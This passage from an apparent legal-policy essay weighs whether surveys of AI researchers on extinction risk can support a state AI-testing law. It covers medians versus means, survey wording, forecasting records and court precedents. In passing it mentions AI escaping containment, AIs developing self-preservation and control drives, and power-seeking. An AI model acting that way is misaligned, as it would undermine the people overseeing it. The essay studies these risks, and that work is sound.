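Tim van Erven, the machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asks about extinction without specifying a mechanism or making clear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He is right about the general question. But the loss-of-control question names a type of cause and drew higher answers, so adding a mechanism would not necessarily have produced lower estimates.

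Other parts of the survey do describe mechanisms. One summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out people's literal instructions even where these differ from what they want. In 2023, 54% of those who received it called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The team also asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this trait is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction, so a developer could use the answer against the state.

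Van Erven's complaint matters in court mainly because a state that cannot say how the disaster would happen will struggle to show that testing models before release would make it less likely. The state needs technical evidence to show this. Dietterich similarly called for research to assess each risk and benefit carefully, and said he did not think most respondents were doing so.

Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. This is a good reason to run the survey and use it as evidence of concern, but it does not address the objection that respondents had too little basis for choosing a number.

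### A forecast reported as a probability

A well-designed survey question does not help a legislature if the report describes the question wrongly. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts and others to forecast AI progress. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks.

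The 23% was a forecast of how panellists would vote, not that probability. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the institute's form asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard compared this with predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which is very different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

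A footnote in the report made matters worse by describing the question in a third way, as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. The differences are easier to see in an example from titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

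0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

So an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. But the institute asked for a different forecast, the share of panellists who will vote "rapid". Under the panel's scoring rule, the best answer is the average share across all the ways the future might go. That average would match the expert's own probability of rapid progress if the expert expected the whole panel to agree and to be right.

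Few respondents are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. According to titotal, the question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one experienced forecaster admitted to misreading it. Readers of a corrected report still could not tell which question respondents thought they were answering.

The institute's researchers asked the question this way because they can score a forecast of the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

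A legislature that copied the original sentence into a statute in November would have enacted a claim that no longer appeared in its source. The panel's report presented a share of people as a probability. Articles claiming that 5% of researchers expect extinction make the reverse mistake, a common one about ESPAI, by presenting a probability as a share of people. Both quantities are percentages, so a staff member would have to check the questionnaire as well as the number to catch either error.

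### Claims that hold under every wording

Some statements about the 2023 respondents are true for all four ESPAI questions. When a statement depends on one question, a state that uses it should name that question.

| Claim about those who answered | Questions that support it |
|---|---|
| At least half gave a chance of 5% or more | All four |
| More than a third gave 10% or more | All four |
| At least half gave 10% or less | All four |
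| The mean was above 14% | The three extinction questions |
| The median was 10% | Loss-of-control only |
| Most gave 10% or more | Loss-of-control only |
| The median was 5% for the next 100 years | 100-year only |
| The median chance of extinction alone was 5% | None |

The claims in the first three rows are safest if the finding names ESPAI, because a separate 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences got a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. The claims also depend on the answer format, since respondents answered all four questions in percentages. The median could be much lower under the "1 in X" form, which nobody has tried on researchers.

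A state that wants to show that researchers are concerned can reduce this weakness by also citing answers that involve no probabilities, such as respondents' support for safety research and their view of Russell's argument. Those answers do not show how likely extinction is, but the dispute over percentages and odds does not affect them.

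## What a median means when answers differ a thousandfold

Among respondents who read the same question, some put the chance of catastrophe at zero and others put it at 50% or more. A developer's lawyer will argue that the respondents share no view a legislature could rely on, and a state that cites only the median will have trouble replying.

### How far apart the answers were

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) no chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% gave it at least a 50% chance, up from 3% in 2016.

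| Chance given to an "extremely bad" outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0% | 25% | At most 36% |
| At least 5% | At least 50% | 58% |
| At least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| At least 50% | 9% | At most 12% |

The two upper limits for 2023 are calculated from other published figures. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so at most 36% can have given the worst outcome zero. The limit on high answers follows from the mean of 9%. Even if everyone who gave 5% or more gave the lowest answer possible, they would account for about half of that mean, and the remainder allows at most 12% of respondents to have answered 50% or above. A state should calculate the exact shares and the quartiles from the public data before it cites the survey, because the developer will calculate them too.

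Only about 27% of respondents in 2022 gave an answer above 0% and below 10%, the range that contains the median. The rest answered either 0% or at least 10%, which is twice the median.

The extinction questions also drew some very high answers. On the general question in 2023, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Because everyone else answered below 10%, that 47% must have averaged between 23% and 34%.

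Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament disagreed even more. Their forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 are sometimes quoted as ranging from one in a million to 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a forum analysis of the tournament's data, converts 163 forecasts into annual risks and finds a 5th percentile of about 1.2 in 100 million and a 95th percentile of 0.593%. Compounding each of these annual risks (*a*) over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, as 1 − (1 − *a*)^78, gives the quoted range.

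The range is correct, but it omits seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. It also pools superforecasters with specialists in several risks, so a lawyer should not present it as a measure of disagreement among AI researchers.

### Nine answers and three averages

Suppose nine researchers answer 0%, 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by nine, or 15.1%. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers. A single zero makes it zero, so analysts usually leave zeros out. The geometric mean of the other eight answers is about 1.8%.

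The table shows what happens to each summary when one researcher gives a different answer.

| Summary | Original answers | 0.001% becomes 0.000001% | 80% becomes 99% | 5% becomes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Mean | 15.1% | 15.1% | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| Geometric mean, without the zero | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. A researcher who answered 80% could change that to 99% without affecting the median, but if the middle researcher changed from 5% to 2%, the median could fall by more than half.

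The mean depends mostly on the high answers. The answer of 80% makes up 59% of the total. Changing an answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million would barely change the mean, although a legislator might think that difference decisive.

The geometric mean responds to ratios, so changing one answer from 1% to 0.1% lowers it as much as changing one from 10% to 1%. This makes sense if people who give tiny answers have good reasons for them, but it also gives a careless tiny answer great influence. The geometric mean of all nine answers also depends on what the researcher who answered 0% meant. It is 0.6% if they meant one in a million and 0.3% if they meant one in a billion.

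Adamczewski (2024) ran into this problem in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* with the 2023 answers about when machines will match human workers. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of odds, which is similar to the geometric mean but uses *p*/(1 − *p*) in place of each probability *p*. It averages 1% and 10% to 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is about 5% for both pairs. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds because so many of the forecasts were practically 0% or 100%. On the 2022 outcome question, an analyst who wanted a geometric mean would have to drop the most sceptical quarter of the sample or invent numbers for them. A developer would rightly object to dropping them and could dispute any invented number.

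The headlines about the 2023 survey depended on the use of the median rather than the mean. According to Scientific American, headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which was the median answer. The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, so the headlines could have reported a chance of about one in six. In the tournament, the mean annual risk was 22 times the geometric mean of the same forecasts.

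The median is the middle respondent's answer. The mean is the probability an outsider should adopt if they think each respondent is equally likely to be right. A legislature that cites either should say which, and should not switch to the mean when it wants a larger number.

### Sampling error and disagreement

A survey of 2,704 people can measure a share quite precisely. If *p* is the share and *n* is the number of respondents, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 58% who gave at least a 5% chance on the outcome question, the margin is about two percentage points either way. Four times as many respondents would halve it. The formula assumes that respondents are a random sample of researchers, so it does not account for non-response bias.

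A witness who mentions a margin of two points should explain that it applies to the share of researchers who hold a given opinion. A judge could easily take it to mean that the risk of extinction lies between 3% and 7%. The margin would shrink to zero if every AI researcher answered, even though some would still say 0% and others 80%. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that the confidence band around their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents had come to agree.

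Sampling error matters more when a median lies close to a jump between two popular answers. On the general extinction question, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10% if about 40 of the 1,321 respondents had answered 10% instead of something lower. The loss-of-control median of 10% would have dropped if only four to ten of the 661 respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%. The exact number depends on how the published share was rounded. A state should not base an argument on the difference between these two medians.

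### Whether the median is a fair summary

A median is easiest to defend when everyone is estimating the same thing in roughly the same way, as when several surveyors measure one field. The ESPAI respondents had no common model of how AI might cause a catastrophe. One may have imagined terrorists with an engineered virus, another may have imagined a system that escapes its developers' control, and a third may have doubted that AI would ever be capable of either. Their median does not correspond to any one account of the danger, so there is no single set of assumptions behind it to examine.

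The median can also mislead when opinion splits into camps. Suppose 51 researchers put the risk at 0.1% and 50 put it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, but if one person changes sides it becomes 20%. Adamczewski found a similar split in forecasts of when machines will be able to do every occupation. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The answers about extinction are less clearly split, but in 2022 fairly few of them were close to the median.

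The median is hard to manipulate, because a few activists answering 100% or a few sceptics answering 0% would barely move it. AI Impacts also accepts that many people who entered 0% or 1% may have meant a tiny fraction of a percent, but points out that this doesn't change the median and barely changes the mean.

The median probability that researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome has stayed at 5% since 2016, though largely different people answered each time. This suggests that no single unusual sample produced it. But the median is also stable because it depends only on the middle of the range of answers. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who gave at least a 50% chance tripled without changing the median. A state can use the stable median to show that concern has lasted, but it should not claim that researchers' opinions have stayed the same.

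Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of the middle half of answers with any summary figure, and is much more confident in that advice than in the choice between mean and median. For the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048, the median answer is 20% and the middle half runs from 1% to 60%. The same format would suit estimates of extinction risk, because a judge would see both the middle respondent's answer and how widely the answers vary.

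### When averaging works

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported a case in which the median guess was accurate even though many guesses were poor. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, had guessed how much meat an ox would yield. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The visitors could see the animal, most had some experience of livestock, and about as many guessed too high as too low.

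Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the correlation ρ does not. Even if ρ is only 0.1, answers from 2,704 researchers are about as informative as ten independent estimates.

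AI researchers could all make the same mistake for several reasons. They read the same papers and news, and they answered in the same format, when answer format strongly affected the public's estimates in another survey. None of them has seen an AI catastrophe that they could check their judgment against. Nobody can measure how correlated their errors are while the true probability is unknown, so the survey's size is little evidence that its median is accurate.

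The mean also tends to overstate small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.01%, a researcher can guess too low by at most 0.01 percentage points but too high by almost 100. The overestimates will then raise the mean far more than the underestimates lower it, even if equal numbers of people make each mistake. The median avoids this bias because it is accurate whenever as many people guess above the truth as below it.

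Grace and colleagues concede that the wide spread of answers limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. They add that averaging many noisy predictions has been fairly accurate in other settings, but leave open how informative the averages are here.

### The formula in *Dennis*

The Supreme Court came close to multiplying harm by probability in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four Justices, adopted appeals court judge Learned Hand's test, under which courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger.

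A state might want to put the survey results directly into this formula. Human extinction is about as grave as an evil can be, so the expected harm stays large even after a heavy discount for improbability. The mean fits better than the median because the formula calculates an expected loss. If a judge thought two researchers were equally likely to be right, and one answered 0% and the other 20%, the judge should treat the risk as 10%. On the general question, using the mean instead of the median would raise the risk from 5% to 16.2%, more than tripling the expected harm. The developer would answer that at least two-thirds of that mean comes from the 47% of respondents who gave 10% or more.

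*Dennis* is a poor basis for an AI statute in any case. Its formula did not win a majority of the justices, and critics have long attacked the decision for letting the government imprison people for advocating ideas. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court protected such advocacy unless it is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. An extinction that might come decades from now could not meet the imminence requirement, so a state would have to argue that its law does not punish advocacy.

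Hand's formula did reappear in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), where a trial judge had restricted reporting on a murder case to protect the jury from publicity. The Supreme Court applied the formula and struck down the order. It called the judge's prediction about the jurors speculative because he was dealing with "factors unknown and unknowable". A developer could say the same of a forecast of human extinction. The case shows that even when a harm is serious, the government must prove that it is likely and that milder measures would fail.

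### One in a billion and one in a thousand

A more useful precedent concerns how large a risk must be before it deserves attention. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the Supreme Court set aside the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that the agency first had to show that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit.

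Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk. But if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene will be fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it. He left the agency to judge the cases in between, and denied that he was imposing a "mathematical straitjacket".

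The decision interprets a workplace safety statute and does not bind a legislature, but it offers a threshold that no party to an AI lawsuit invented. The comparison is fairly natural because a 0.1% chance of extinction within a person's lifetime would expose that person to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. It is less exact for most of the ESPAI questions, which have no time limit and do not separate extinction from other disasters.

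In 2023, 58% of respondents to the outcome question gave at least a 5% chance, which is fifty times Stevens's higher example of 0.1%. The extinction questions gave a similar result. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of those answers was 5%, so at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. A state could therefore find that most respondents put the risk above 0.1%, even though they disagreed greatly about how far above.

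The share of respondents whose estimate exceeds a threshold such as 0.1% is better evidence of concern than a median. It shows the court how many respondents disagree, whereas a median reduces incompatible estimates to one number that few people may hold. The share can also stay the same when individual answers are far off. Someone who answered 5% could have overstated the risk almost fiftyfold, and the corrected answer would still be above 0.1%.

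There are also good arguments against reporting the share of respondents above a threshold. Whoever picks the threshold can pick the result. A state that wants to show a majority can report the share who answered 5% or more, and a developer that wants to show a minority can use 10%. A share also gives an answer of 0.2% the same weight as one of 90%. And it differs less from the median than it seems to, because the median fixes the share at half and reports the threshold, while a threshold share fixes the threshold and reports the share.

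In the Benzene case, Stevens allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. A state will say that a majority of researchers is such a body. The developer can also reply that the agency was interpreting data on workers exposed to a known chemical, and that a survey of opinions without data is a weaker kind of scientific thought.

A legislature can still use a threshold despite these objections, but it should choose it carefully. It should take the threshold from existing law or practice, fix it before looking at the results, and report the result for at least one other threshold. It should also avoid 5% and 10%, because so many people give exactly those answers. On the outcome question, 58% gave *at least* 5%, but the published figures show only that between 38% and 58% gave *more than* 5%. Changing "at least" to "more than" could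 therefore turn a majority into a minority. Few people are likely to answer exactly 0.1%, so a threshold there largely avoids the problem.

### Whether any risk would then justify any law

A developer may object that this reasoning applies to any risk of extinction, however improbable. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths. If the legislature also counts everyone who might be born later, the expected loss could be enormous at any probability above zero. Philosophers call a related puzzle Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed thief promises a reward so vast that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value, even though the thief is very unlikely to deliver.

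The objection defeats any argument that relies only on how much is at stake. Such an argument would justify banning AI, but it would equally justify forcing AI development forward if someone suggested a tiny chance that AI will save humanity from an asteroid. A legislature therefore can't use it to choose between the two.

A minimum threshold is one way to stop this. Stevens dismissed the one-in-a-billion risk without asking how many people drink chlorinated water, and he rejected the government's reading of the statute partly because it would have let the agency impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit. A state that accepts a threshold can no longer argue that any possibility of extinction is enough, but it can argue that the median answer in its survey is far above the probabilities to which the objection applies. The developer can still argue that the true risk may be far below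 the researchers' estimates, and the state then needs evidence about the danger itself.

The other limit is that a statute's benefit depends on how much risk it removes. If the chance of extinction is 5% and mandatory testing removes a hundredth of it, the benefit is 0.05 percentage points, or four million expected deaths avoided among people now alive. If testing removes none of the risk, the benefit is zero, however terrible extinction would be. Under intermediate scrutiny, courts also compare the law with other measures, so a state would struggle to defend a rule that makes developers publish everything if confidential testing would reduce the risk as much.

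## Whether AI researchers can forecast this at all

A developer could accept the survey's sampling, wording and averages and still object that the respondents cannot know the answer. Building AI systems teaches people about how models learn and where they fail, but much less about how governments, armies and companies would behave once machines outperformed people, and humanity's survival would depend partly on that behavior. There are also no past cases of human extinction from which anyone could estimate a rate.

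Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI's development. They still think that researchers' familiarity with the technology makes their guesses useful. A developer's lawyer will quote the concession without mentioning this defense of the survey.

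### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They find only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability.

One way to estimate the probability of an event is to count similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

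When there are no past cases to count, a forecaster can sometimes calculate a risk from theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent model for extinction risk from AI, because the main unknowns are technical progress and politics.

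The remaining basis for a forecast is judgment. A good record may be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot help with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of everything. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates every chance below that, sometimes enormously. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before a standard scoring rule was 95% likely to rank the accurate one higher.

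That number is a weaker objection than it seems, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event also had a true chance below 1%. A long test of rare events could therefore identify a researcher who habitually overestimates their probability. But ESPAI included no such test, and a good score on rare accidents would not prove skill at forecasting extinction. The lack of a reference class is a stronger objection than the number of questions needed.

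Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. American constitutional law is less strict. In *Turner*, Congress burdened cable operators' speech because of a forecast that four Justices found unconvincing, and the Court still upheld the statute. Their claim that people who want restrictions must justify their estimates is closer to constitutional law, since intermediate scrutiny puts that burden on the state.

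A state can object that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. That prediction has no reference class either, and, as a commenter under the essay pointed out, it is hard to be confident of it while maintaining that nobody can estimate the risk.

Another commenter noted that AI risk has no baseline without safety work, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. By contrast, people can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike if no one tries to deflect it, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. The ESPAI questions did not tell respondents how much safety work or regulation to assume. A researcher who answered 5% may have expected governments to step in, in which case the risk without a law would be higher. A legislature therefore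 can't treat 5% as the risk without its statute.

### Forecasts that can now be scored

The same surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and those forecasts can be scored, unlike forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind because success in forecasting past milestones is some evidence of success with future ones.

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. The table gives the dates by which respondents thought each task had an even chance of being feasible.

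| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a payment processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Coding agents could do it by 2026 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model without help | 2023 | By 2028 | Coding agents could do it by 2026 |
| Prove publishable mathematical theorems | 2023 | More than ten years away | AI was doing it by 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | About 2054 | AI did it in September 2026 |

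The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In September 2026, AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median forecast in the 2024 survey was 2054. That forecast was about 28 years too late. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, among those that people resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

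A table like this exaggerates how much the researchers underestimated the pace of AI progress. If they gave a task an even chance of becoming feasible by 2054, their forecast can be shown to be too late as soon as AI does the task, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2054 has passed. So in 2026, the only distant milestones anyone can score are those reached early. A fair test would take every task whose forecast date has arrived and count how many AI can do. Either side could run this test from the survey's published forecasts, though they would argue about tasks such as folding laundry, which a robot might manage in a demonstration but not in a shop.

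Forecasts for a fixed date avoid this bias, because they can miss in either direction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected many such forecasts. Todd, who writes about the prospects for advanced AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of them with what happened.

| Measure | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | On average, well below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
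| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Mostly below 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The 23% and 32% figures are Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most but still far too low. The third row measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

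In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. On AI's abilities, at least, domain experts have therefore forecast better than forecasting specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that anyone who gives estimates of extinction risk any weight should prefer those of forecasting specialists, because past research found that domain experts forecast worse.

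Todd's review has limits as evidence. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. Scores on tests of mathematics, programming and task length also tend to rise together, so several misses may reflect one mistake about the general pace of progress. The panel's experts are not the ESPAI respondents. Even so, the two sources agree, and Todd's review includes misses that are unflattering to its author, such as a forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. It is fair to say that AI researchers have recently underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities.

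Forecasters did better on AI's effects. Most, including Todd, expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Why the misses do not settle the size of the risk

The chance of a catastrophe from HLMI is the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI arrives) × P(catastrophe if HLMI arrives)

The milestones test how well researchers judge whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, or at least how soon, but not how well they judge the risk of extinction if it does. A respondent who had thought HLMI only 80% likely, and then became certain of it, would raise an overall extinction estimate of 4% only to 5%. The outcome question asks respondents to assume HLMI anyway, so a mistake about its arrival need not affect their answers.

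Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast for when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an even chance of existing moved 13 years earlier, but their estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not rise.

A state can still use the researchers' forecasting record to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who suspect that researchers overestimate the danger because people enter the field believing that AI will change the world. If that belief had distorted their forecasts, they would probably have predicted too much progress, but they predicted too little. The state could add that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which might raise the second factor as well. That is plausible, but the survey does not show it.

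A state's lawyer might also cite Aaronson (2026), *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic about an AI takeover was when certain warning signs appeared, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium problems. Aaronson thinks those signs have now appeared. The recollection is useful for challenging an expert who once named such a sign and has since dropped it, but it doesn't show that the sign was a good one.

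The developer will draw the opposite lesson, that a court has little reason to trust researchers about extinction risk if they misjudged by decades what AI could do in mathematics, a subject close to their own. The developer can also argue that researchers were wrong about what such an ability would mean. They expected AI to solve a Millennium problem at about the time machines could do every human task, but AI solved one while most people's jobs carried on as before.

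Neither argument is a reason to raise or lower the 5% estimate. Researchers could have expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did whether the true risk is 0.01% or 30%. But these errors widen the range of estimates that a reasonable person might believe. They also help a state respond to a developer who argues that testing for a dangerous ability is premature because experts think it is decades away. The state can reply that experts recently said the same about AI solving Millennium Prize problems.

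### Field's survey and the arguments researchers have not read

Judging the second factor requires knowing something about the arguments for and against a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI specialists on how well they knew the ideas behind those arguments. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study.

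Participants in Field's survey rated nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

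These are correlations, and the two groups overlap. Of the researchers surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A legislator who holds both opinions might vote for a modest law.

The best-known result concerns instrumental convergence, the theory that an advanced AI would pursue certain intermediate goals, such as protecting itself, whatever its final goal. Field's abstract reports that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it, but the paper's table shows that 21% knew it well or fairly well and that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it. A brief that repeats the abstract's claim will therefore contradict the paper's own table.

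People who knew the theory better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the subject at least fairly well, 15% believed that people can always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

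Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the research. If so, a better-informed profession would give estimates higher than 5%. But worry may also lead people to the research, since those who already fear losing control of AI have more reason to learn these terms than those who find the idea silly.

In a small experiment, Field's study randomly assigned participants one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. If ignorance were the main reason for lack of concern, the warnings should have raised concern. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but the change could have been due to chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because a short extract can't teach someone a whole subject and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

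Another problem is that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, as Field admits. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the theory best and were by far the least sceptical, so they could account for much of the weak correlation. It is worth recalculating the correlation without them before relying on it.

The familiarity figures matter more to a developer than the correlation does, because they suggest that many AI researchers who estimate the risk of losing control have not studied the main theory of how that would happen. The developer can add that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. The state can correctly answer that the gap in knowledge discredits low estimates as much as high ones, but this does not help it prove the 5% figure.

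### Whether lawmakers have a better source

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing. Whether a legislature regulates AI or leaves it alone, it is guessing how serious the danger is. Without a trustworthy model, Grace argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

This is a good answer to the claim that lawmakers should ignore the survey altogether, but a weaker one to a developer who proposes a different source. Superforecasters have shown more skill on short-term political questions but did worse than AI experts on recent AI progress. Company leaders' forecasts of that progress were the closest, but they have products to sell and, in some cases, a statute they oppose. Structured expert elicitation requires experts to give reasons for their estimates and often tests them first.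 That would address several objections to ESPAI, though not the objection that there are no past extinctions to learn from. For a law about dangerous abilities, direct tests of current models are better evidence than any of these, because other people can repeat them.

Grace does not claim much precision for the forecasts. The same FAQ says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable, and that urgent, more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A state could defend a testing requirement on that basis if the tests also caught more ordinary dangers, such as AI help with cyberattacks.

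A judge deciding whether to admit expert testimony supporting the 5% figure would be harder to satisfy. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which led to the modern version of Rule 702, the Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether a method can be and has been tested, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, whether it has been peer reviewed and whether specialists generally accept it. The survey has passed peer review, but the reviewers did not certify that its respondents can predict extinction. Nobody can test that ability or state an error rate for it. The nearest available record, of forecasts about AI's capabilities, shows large errors.

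Saying that no better estimate exists would not help the expert, because a court can refuse to hear any answer to a question it decides nobody can answer reliably. A legislature can't avoid the question this way, since doing nothing is also a choice, which is one reason for the deference in *Turner*. The state should therefore use Grace's argument to explain why its lawmakers were entitled to consider researchers' opinions. If it calls an expert to testify that the risk is 5%, the judge is more likely to apply the stricter test.

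## Whether other surveys of experts agree

A second survey can test whether the first recorded researchers' opinions correctly, though no survey can show that a forecast of human extinction is accurate. Other teams have found that a sizeable share of researchers take an AI catastrophe seriously. There is much less agreement about how likely one is. The surveys most similar to ESPAI are also the least independent of it.

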